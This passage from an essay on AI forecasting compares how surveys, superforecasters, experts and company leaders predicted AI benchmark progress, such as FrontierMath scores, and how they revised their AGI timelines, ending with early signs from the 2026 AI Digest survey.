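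The results also depend on who answered. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. More than six months later, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was still higher than most of the LEAP panel's forecasts. Most of the panel therefore expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than the median AI Digest respondent had expected for the end of 2025. Part of the difference may come from the starting scores, since Epoch AI's test of o3 gave a lower result than OpenAI's. But AI Digest had also recruited people who followed AI closely and expected a lot from it. A survey of the same number of sceptics would probably have missed by much more, and its organisers could have concluded that forecasters can't predict benchmarks.

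Todd also ranks the groups. In this ranking, superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, AI experts were in between, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The XPT supports the first part of the ranking. But by spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters were slightly more optimistic than its experts. They expected an AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts said 2030. The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier misses, but LEAP and the XPT also had different members.

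Todd's rule that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months happened in six to 18 is too kind to them. If an event predicted in six months takes 18, progress has come at a third of the predicted speed, far worse than any overall grade that *AI 2027* received. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among the five prominent predictions it has settled. The four failures include forecasts that by the end of 2025, AI would write 90% of code and be smarter than any human. The site is anonymous and deliberately collects "the loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about leaders' forecasts in general.

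Some of the panel's errors were even larger when measured the same way. Todd's forecast had FrontierMath scores reaching 97% in 2030, about five years after the forecast, but AI reached 94% in little more than one year, so progress was roughly four or five times as fast as expected. Even the leaders' 18-month delays are a smaller error, so Todd may be right that the leaders were closer on the questions where AI advanced fastest.

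Many forecasters have also kept revising in the same direction. According to Sarma and colleagues, the AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. One such change could be a sensible response to ChatGPT and GPT-4. But if a group can predict that its next revision will also move the date earlier, it should make that revision now. The AI Futures Project's revisions show why this is hard. The group moved its dates later during 2025, when progress looked slow on some measures, and then had to move them earlier again. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* said that AI's progress in coding over the previous three to five months had been faster than the group expected.

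### Early signs from the 2026 survey

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion. The survey closed on 25 January, and the organisers can't settle the questions about the end of 2026 until the year is over.

The survey includes a question about the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of the benchmark. In Manifold's copy of the question, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026?*, traders at one point thought 60–70% the most likely range and gave only a 4% chance to 90% or more. By September, according to Todd, AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath. AI may not have done as well on Tier 4, but the result suggests that the traders gave the top range too small a chance. Their prices aren't the survey's forecasts, but if respondents thought similarly, their forecasts may turn out to be far too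 low, on a benchmark that the previous year's respondents forecast almost perfectly.

Public concern about AI may again change less than people expect. In August the AI Futures Project said that AI seemed much more prominent in public life than a year earlier, but that the poll it had chosen for grading *AI 2027* still showed no increase.
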